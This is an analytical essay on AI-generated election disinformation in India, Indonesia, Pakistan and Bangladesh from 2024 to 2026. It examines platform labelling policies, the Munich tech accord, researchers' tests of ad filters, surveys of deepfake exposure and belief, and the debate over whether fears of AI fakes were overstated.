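Meta's most specific promise was that, from 1 January 2024, political advertisers worldwide would have to disclose certain uses of AI or other digital alteration. Clegg (2023) wrote in *How Meta Is Planning for Elections in 2024* that the rule applied to photorealistic images or video, or realistic audio, that depicted real people saying or doing things they had not, realistic people who did not exist, or realistic events that had not happened. Klepper (2023) reported in *Meta updates AI deepfake policy for political ads* that users would see the label when they clicked on the ad. Anyone who scrolled past would therefore miss it. Paul (2023) reported in *Meta bars political advertisers from using generative AI ads tools* that Meta also barred these advertisers from its own generative ad tools. They could still use other companies' tools.

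The disclosure rule covered ads but not unpaid posts, so Golkar would have had to disclose the Suharto video only if the party had run it as an ad. Prabowo's cartoon was exempt even as an ad because it was not photorealistic. More importantly, the rule relied on advertisers to report themselves, and those with something to hide had little reason to do so.

Meta promised to label AI content in ordinary posts. It already labeled photorealistic images from its own generator, and Meta (2024) said in its plan for India that it was building tools to label images from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock. It relied on users to disclose AI-generated video and audio. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the wider labels began in May 2024. By then Pakistan and Indonesia had voted, and India was in the middle of voting. Google made similar promises in *Supporting the 2024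 Indian General Election* (2024). It required advertisers to disclose synthetic content in election ads and said YouTube would "soon" require creators to disclose realistic altered videos.

On 16 February, two days after Indonesia voted, 20 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed the AI Elections Accord's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) at the Munich Security Conference. It covered convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that deceptively fake candidates or election officials, or that give voters false information about how to vote. The companies committed to eight steps, including developing watermarks and other ways to trace AI content, assessing their models for risk, trying to detect deceptive content on their platforms, and telling the public what they were doing.

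The accord's wording was soft. Companies would be "seeking to detect" fakes and "working toward" attaching machine-readable information to AI content, but they did not commit to banning or removing deepfakes. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told O'Brien and Swenson that no one was trying to "impose a straitjacket on everybody". The accord excluded models meant for research or mainly for business customers. It covered only large platforms and openly available foundation models, so it did not apply to small firms like Jadoun's. The companies acknowledged cheapfakes but made no commitments about them. ElevenLabs, whose tool the PTI had used to clone Imran Khan's voice, signed at the launch, but Midjourney, which had supplied the best-known AI image of the Indonesian campaign, did not.

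The accord later grew to 27 signatories, and the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reviewed their progress reports in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It found that 85 percent had given some information to a US senator who asked, but fewer than half had sent an update for the accord's website. Across three chances to report, companies addressed about two thirds of their commitments on average. The Brennan Center took their claims at face value because the accord provided no independent audit or agreed measures of progress. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok reported the most. X told the senator that its safety teams "remain alert" but named no specific measure.

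### Testing the platforms with false and violent ads

Outside groups tested the platforms' filters directly by submitting ads that broke the rules and withdrawing them before they could run.

In February and March 2024, the digital rights group Access Now and the campaign group Global Witness wrote 16 short pieces of election disinformation in English and translated them into Hindi and Telugu. They turned these into 48 video ads showing plain text on a coloured background. One ad stated that the voting age had risen to 21, and another told women they could vote by text message. According to their report, *Votes will not be counted* (2024), YouTube approved all 48. YouTube's policy gave the claim that people could vote by text as an example of prohibited misinformation.

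Google replied that none of the ads had run. It said that passing "an initial technical check" did not mean an ad would escape later enforcement, and that the researchers had deleted the ads before the remaining reviews. The test therefore can't show how many ads YouTube would have caught later. But Google's reply doesn't explain why the first check in India missed ads of a kind that YouTube evidently could catch at that stage. In a similar test before the 2022 US midterm elections, YouTube rejected every ad and banned the testers' channel. Global Witness later found that YouTube and TikTok stopped all its test ads in the United Kingdom. In Brazil in 2022, however, YouTube had approved them all.

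Between 8 and 13 May, the campaign group Ekō, working with India Civil Watch International, tested Meta by submitting 22 ads in English, Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Kannada. Each had an image made with Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or Dall-E, such as a person burning a voting machine. According to Ekō's *As India election underway, Meta approves series of violent, inflammatory, Islamophobic AI-generated ads* (2024), Meta approved 14 within 24 hours. Some called for the burning of Muslims, and one called for the execution of a prominent opposition politician. Meta rejected five ads for hate speech or incitement, and three more because they might be political ads, which the researchers' dummy accounts had no authorisation to run.

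The figure of 14 out of 22 is not a reliable measure of Meta's error rate, because the sample was small and the researchers got at least one violent ad through by changing a few words or the picture after Meta had flagged it. Real propagandists would do the same, though, and Meta approved the revised ads in less than 12 hours. The test is weaker evidence about AI labels. Ekō criticised Meta for not labelling any of the images, but Meta's rule for ads relied on advertisers to disclose their use of AI, and these ads never appeared. The more serious failure was that Meta approved calls to kill people, which its rules banned whether or not AI had made the images.

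Meta replied to Ekō by asking for details of the ads and restating its policies. It said that it removed violating content regardless of how it was created and that advertisers were responsible for obeying the law. A spokesperson later told Storyboard18 that Meta could not comment on the claims because the researchers had deleted the ads immediately. The researchers had to delete them to avoid publishing incitement during an election. Earlier in the campaign, Ekō and its partners had also reported a network whose real ads on Meta spread hate speech and disinformation to millions of Indian voters.

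### A voluntary code, and promises that changed

Ekō timed its ads for India's "silence period", the 48 hours before each phase of voting, when the election commission prohibits campaign advertising. Meta's systems did not block ads during those hours. Under a voluntary code that platforms joined in 2019, the commission could flag unlawful content through a priority channel, and Meta said it took down any ad the commission reported in that period. In the United States, Meta chose to block new political ads in the final week of the campaign, although, judging by Clegg's explanation, no law required it to. Meta could have built a similar block for India, where a rule already existed.

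The code had a more basic weakness because, as Sinha pointed out, neither the commission nor India's main election law defined political advertising, which left each platform to choose its own definition. Since 2013 the commission had required parties and candidates to get social media ads certified in advance, but a report he cited found it "highly unclear" whether Meta checked for certification. Google said it asked for certificates "where necessary". Public rules for AI were no firmer. In March 2024 the government told companies to seek permission before releasing unreliable AI models, then withdrew the instruction two weeks later. In May the election commission told parties to remove deepfakes within three hours of receiving notice, but did not define what counted as notice.

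In February 2024, 15 organisations and more than 200 individuals asked the parties to pledge publicly not to make deceptive synthetic media, and according to Waghre none did. On the eve of a state election in Maharashtra that November, the BJP's official account posted what it called leaked recordings implicating a rival politician in a scam. Fact-checkers' analyses suggest that at least three of the recordings were AI-generated. The posts were still up in January 2026, and Waghre found no public sign that the commission had acted.

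Some of the companies' promises had also changed by then. The commitments in the Munich accord ran only "through 2024". In July of that year, Meta planned to stop removing videos solely for breaking its manipulated-video policy and to rely on labels unless a post broke another rule, according to Meta's *Approach to Labeling AI-Generated Content and Manipulated Media*. This followed advice from its Oversight Board, which preferred labels to removal for media that was merely misleading. Meta then moved the label for images that users had edited with AI into a menu, as MediaPost's *Meta To Make Labels For Content Edited, Modified By AI Tools Less Prominent* reported, but kept a visible label on images made entirely with AI. A deepfake made by altering a real photograph could therefore carry a less obvious label than a harmless image made entirely with AI. Meta kept its disclosure rule for political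 ads and still lists it on a help page.

India's election commission, by contrast, asked parties in January 2025 to label synthetic campaign material. That October it required labels to cover at least 10 percent of the visible area and parties to keep records of what they made. Official BJP accounts nevertheless posted synthetic material that demonised Muslims and Congress leaders through much of 2025, and Waghre found that few, if any, of the posts followed the labelling rules.

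## How common and how effective AI fakes proved to be

### Counting AI content in India

WhatsApp encrypts its messages, so moderators cannot see them and researchers have to ask users to share them. Garimella and Chauchard did this in the study that produced the most quoted figure on AI in India's election. Gupta and Mathews report that the study covered 500 mobile internet users in Uttar Pradesh and that only 1% of 1,858 viral messages contained AI-generated content. According to Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Garimella and Chauchard started from about 2 million messages and found AI content in fewer than two dozen of the viral ones.

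Garimella's *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, an earlier draft of the research, explains that volunteers donated data from their WhatsApp groups. Garimella kept the items WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times", and annotators examined each one by hand.

One percent of 1,858 is about 19 messages. If every message were an independent draw, the standard error would be √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,858), or 0.23 percentage points, and a simple 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) would be roughly 0.5% to 1.5%.

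The messages were not independent, because each user supplied nearly four on average, and someone whose groups enjoy AI pictures of gods may supply several of them. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of messages per user and ρ measures how alike one user's messages are. If m is 3.7 and ρ is 0.2 (an illustrative value), the variance grows by about half and the interval widens to roughly 0.4% to 1.6%. The uncertainty is larger than this because neighbours also share groups and the users in the draft came from only three villages. Even so, the share would have to be many times higher for AI to make up much of what these people forwarded.

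The dates of the data are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Garimella's draft used messages from August to October 2023, about six months before voting began. It covered about 400 users and roughly 2,000 viral items, fewer than a dozen of them AI-generated, so the published numbers come from a somewhat different version of the data. They probably come from the same months, in which case the 1% figure describes WhatsApp before the campaign. The users were also volunteers rather than a random sample, and the annotators had no reliable way to recognise AI-written text.

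Some of the AI items were deceptive, such as pictures of a supposed new railway station in Ayodhya. Others were inspirational videos. One showed a muscular Hindu monk abusing Muslims, which is harmful whether or not viewers think the monk is real.

For the election itself, Gupta and Mathews cite Shakti, a Google-backed fact-checking project, which found that 2% of the stories it reviewed involved deepfakes or other AI content. This is a share of what fact-checkers chose to examine, while the WhatsApp figure is a share of everything that went viral, true or false, so the two numbers don't confirm each other even though they are close. Gupta and Mathews don't say how many stories Shakti reviewed, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval from their article.

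India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which checked clips the public sent to a tipline, gave a similar account in an article for the World Economic Forum (2024). It saw fewer deepfakes but more videos with synthetic audio tracks, along with many cheapfakes. The unit evidently did not count a cloned voice over real footage as a deepfake. Thomson Reuters Foundation's *'Cheapfakes', not deepfakes, spread election lies in India* describes one of the campaign's most damaging fakes, which someone made without AI, using basic editing tools on old footage to make Home Minister Amit Shah appear to promise an end to caste quotas.

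Gupta and Mathews think AI misinformation was rare largely because most Indian misinformation is in local languages that AI models handled poorly. That may explain why AI text was rare, but it explains much less about pictures, and language will be less of a barrier as the models improve. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which covers India and Taiwan, also reports relatively few deepfakes, but it found a wider range of AI use than people defending against propaganda had expected. In one Indian example, which a count of deepfakes would miss, someone altered a globally viral AI image to draw attention to events that mattered to Indian audiences.

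### What Indonesian voters saw and believed

A fake can reach a large audience even if it is one item among thousands. The best evidence on audiences comes from a survey by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore and the pollster Lembaga Survei Indonesia, which Muhtadi and Wihardja (2024) analysed in *Deepfakes and Selective Belief*. Interviewers questioned 2,020 randomly selected voters in each of two rounds, in November 2023 and from 2 to 9 February 2024, and 1,919 people took part in both. In the second round, they played two deepfakes, one of Surya Paloh scolding Anies Baswedan and one of Prabowo speaking Arabic, and asked people whether they had seen each one before and whether they thought the event had really happened.

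| Deepfake | Had seen or heard it before | Believed it was real |
|---|---|---|
| Paloh scolding Anies | 23.2% | 17.6% |
| Prabowo speaking Arabic | 18.6% | 28.2% |

Muhtadi and Wihardja call this low exposure, but a fifth of a national electorate is a lot of people for one clip, even if some wrongly remembered seeing it. The belief figures need more care because they include people who hadn't seen the clip before the interview. More people believed the Arabic speech than had seen it before, so at least a third of the believers first saw it when the interviewer played it. The 28.2% measures how convincing the clip was, and the clip must have fooled fewer people than that during the campaign.

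The survey also tested for selective exposure, where people seek out material that suits their preferred candidate and avoid the rest, and selective belief, where they accept or reject claims they encounter according to their loyalties. In both rounds, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to vote for each candidate. Muhtadi and Wihardja then checked whether the November ratings predicted who had seen and believed the deepfakes by February, after adjusting for age, sex, income, education and religion.

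The evidence for selective exposure was weak. The only statistically significant result was that people who leaned towards the third candidate, Ganjar Pranowo, were less likely to have seen the Arabic speech. The evidence for selective belief was stronger. The more someone favoured Anies, the less likely they were to believe the clip that humiliated him. Supporters of Anies and Ganjar also tended to doubt the Arabic speech, though that result fell short of the usual threshold for significance.

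Muhtadi and Wihardja argue that using the November ratings rules out any effect of the deepfakes on people's preferences. The argument holds for the Paloh clip, which went viral in January. It is weaker for the Arabic speech, because the communications ministry had listed it as a hoax on 9 November, eight days before the first interviews. Some respondents could have seen it before they gave their first rating.

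People who had finished upper secondary school or university were less likely to believe either clip than people who had not completed primary school, which gives some support to Nighat Dad's worry about less educated voters. People with internet access were more likely to have seen the clips but no more likely to believe them. Older kinds of political claim were heard and believed at least as widely as the deepfakes. About 48% had heard that nepotism influenced the court ruling that let the president's son run for vice-president, and 31% believed it. Loyalty to a candidate predicted belief in such claims more clearly than belief in the deepfakes.

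None of this can show that a fake changed a vote. The second round ended five days before the election, so it recorded how people intended to vote, not how they did. The researchers also had no comparison group that they had kept from seeing the clips during the campaign. If Anies's opponents were more likely to believe a clip against him, believing it would correlate with voting against him even if the clip had changed nobody's mind. To test whether a fake changed votes, a researcher would have to show it to a random half of a group and then find out how both halves voted, which would mean deliberately deceiving people during a real election.

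### Worldwide lists of incidents

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific body, looked for AI use in all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) lists 215 incidents and finds at least one in 80% of the countries. Candidates and parties produced a quarter of the incidents and foreign actors a fifth, while 46% had no known source. Reports described 69% as harmful.

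This is good evidence that AI use had spread to most countries, but the count of 215 doesn't measure how much there was. IPIE built the database from media coverage, so a country with many technology reporters appears to have more incidents than one where fakes circulate unnoticed in a minority language. Journalists also prefer alarming stories, which probably raises the share of harmful incidents. An incident also has no fixed size. *Incident 674* in the AI Incident Database, a separate collection, covers election disinformation across more than 50 countries in a single record.

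IPIE included every reported political use of AI, some of it harmless, so its list can overstate the number of deceptive fakes. But because the list is a collection of news stories, it also cannot show that fakes were rare. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* says there were "just 215 instances" of deepfake disinformation and treats this as reassuring. It also cites a review that found no deceptive intent in 39 of 78 cases from a tracker run by the magazine WIRED.

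*The good, the bad, and the obscure* (Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters, 2026), published in New Media & Society, combined data from two tracking projects and sorted the uses into seven practices: informing, campaigning, dissenting, disinforming, defaming, impostering and spoofing. It treats whether the communicator is authentic and whether the content is correct as separate questions. This is useful for cases like Imran Khan's cloned victory speech, which really came from his party but made a disputed claim about the result. Like IPIE's data, the paper's data cover only uses that came to public attention.

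### Did the forecasters overestimate AI?

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay make the fullest case that they did. They had been sceptical since 2023, so the 2024 elections were a fair test of their view. They collected several counts in which AI made up a small part of the false or misleading material:

| Where, in 2024 | What people counted | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Items checked by professional fact-checkers | 1.9% (deepfakes) |
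| United States | Examples collected by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation during elections | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts | Its own 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |

Simon and Altay also argue that a fake has no effect unless people notice it, and that voters have limited attention and already receive more political material than they can read. They say people who want false stories can find plenty without AI, and that better picture quality adds little because a misleading caption is good enough if it supports what those people already think. They also point out that AI can improve a clip but cannot make its source more trusted.

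Changing votes is harder still. They cite a review of 40 American field experiments, along with nine new experiments, in which campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on candidate choice in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters received an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and turnout barely changed. Messages that GPT-4 tailored to individuals were not significantly more persuasive than its untailored ones.

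Later experiments with chatbots complicate this part of the argument. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had people in the United States, Canada and Poland talk with a chatbot that argued for a candidate. The conversations shifted preferences by more than political video ads typically do. But the participants had agreed to talk with the chatbot, and a campaign would first have to get voters to start a conversation.

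Simon and Altay make a strong case that deepfakes do not swing national elections by changing people's opinions, but their argument applies less well to fakes that give false instructions or false news. The boycott call in Khan's voice could work without changing anyone's opinion of him, as long as his supporters believed he wanted them to stay at home. Research on advertising has little bearing on that kind of deception. Simon and Altay note that people quickly accept surprising news, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II, when it comes from sources they trust, and a voice clone makes a false message seem to come from such a source.

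They also argue that a large effect would have shown up, for instance, in gaps between polls and results. But polls can be wrong for many reasons, and in Pakistan the count itself was disputed. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtle ones. They limit this conclusion to broadly democratic countries and admit that data from elsewhere are thin. In authoritarian settings, they expect internet blackouts, surveillance and intimidation to matter more than AI.

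Another reply is that election results are the wrong thing to measure. *Harmful Hallucinations* (McKay, Tenove and colleagues, 2024) lists deception, harassment and a polluted information environment among the dangers. Fact-checkers count a sexual deepfake that drives a woman out of politics as one item, if at all, and the same goes for attacks on minorities. In 2025 the BJP's Assam branch posted an anti-Muslim video that drew around 5 million views before the party deleted it, according to the Indian fact-checking site Alt News. Branches in Bengal and Delhi followed with communal AI videos of their own.

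Simon and Altay accept that these harms are real and say the fixation on election results distracts from them. They blame the people who abuse the technology, arguing that racists and misogynists have always found ways to hurt others. That is true, but it understates how much easier AI has made it to create a convincing fake nude.

The evidence on trust is weaker. In a small German experiment that they cite, people who saw a deepfake found all kinds of media less credible, even after learning that it was fake. The participants saw one short clip and the researchers did not follow up with them, so the effect may have faded within days. Alarm about AI could also damage trust by giving the losing side a reason to reject a result. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* also says that research did not support the fears of 2024, and warns that policies based on those fears could limit free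 expression.

### Bangladesh in 2026

Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, accepted that 2024 had brought no widespread catastrophe but warned against mistaking this for stability. When Bangladesh voted again on 12 February 2026, a much larger share of debunked claims involved AI than before.

Raso's *2026 election misinformation trends* covers the work of nine fact-checking organisations between 11 December and 20 February. They debunked 1,185 separate pieces of political misinformation, 528 of them directly about the election. AI had generated or altered about 12% of those 528, or roughly 63 items. The share was similar across the full set, at just under 13%, or 150 items.

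The fairest comparison is with Bangladesh's 1.9% in 2024, because both figures are shares of what fact-checkers examined in the same country. India's 1% on WhatsApp is not comparable, because it includes true messages as well as false ones. The AI share in Bangladesh appears to have risen about sixfold in two years. Some of the increase may come from a difference in counting, since the 2024 figure covered deepfakes, while Raso included anything made or altered with AI. Fact-checkers may also have become better at spotting AI content. I would be surprised if these explained the whole increase, because video generators improved enormously in between.

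Cheapfakes still dominated. More than half of the election items were graphic cards made to look like news reports. False claims peaked in the 48 hours before the vote, when campaigning was banned, with 95 election-related items. Fact-checkers recorded only 11 AI items in that period. Raso suggests short rumours about cancellations and withdrawals were quicker to make than AI videos.

Another count shows how much AI material fact-checks leave out. Abrar and Islam, in *Unlabeled AI-generated media floods election campaigns as platforms fail to enforce rules*, logged 576 AI videos on Facebook, 181 on YouTube and 50 on TikTok from the first 15 days of January. They chose 21 Facebook pages and profiles because they regularly posted AI videos, then checked the linked accounts elsewhere. The total of 807 therefore doesn't measure AI's share of all political videos, and they counted a clip again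 for each additional platform it appeared on.

Many of the videos showed invented citizens, such as an old labourer or a Hindu woman, explaining how they would vote. These are not deepfakes, because they imitate no real person, and fact-checkers can find little to debunk in an invented character's opinion. They can still mislead people about who supports a party. Some viewers thanked the characters in the comments as if they were real, though a few comments can't show what most viewers thought. The labels that platforms had promised were missing from 60% of the videos on Facebook, 94% of those on YouTube and all of those on TikTok. Facebook's labels also did not appear on its website or in Facebook Lite, a version of its app.

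Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh's 2026 election* (2026) takes a more alarmed view and calls the vote the country's first "AI-saturated election". It cites 72 AI cases and says that the volume overwhelmed fact-checkers. That is hard to believe, because 72 cases amounts to about one a day, and the same organisations were debunking many more items made without AI. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party was the target in 47 of the 72 cases and won by a landslide. The fakes may still have lost it some votes, but the result gives no sign of a large effect.

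The effect of fakes on smaller contests is harder to judge. On polling day, AI videos falsely showed two independent candidates withdrawing and asking people to vote for a rival. According to an analysis that Raso cites, 22 constituencies were decided by fewer than 5,000 votes. A believable fake withdrawal could matter in a race that close, but nobody has measured how many voters saw either video or changed their vote because of it.
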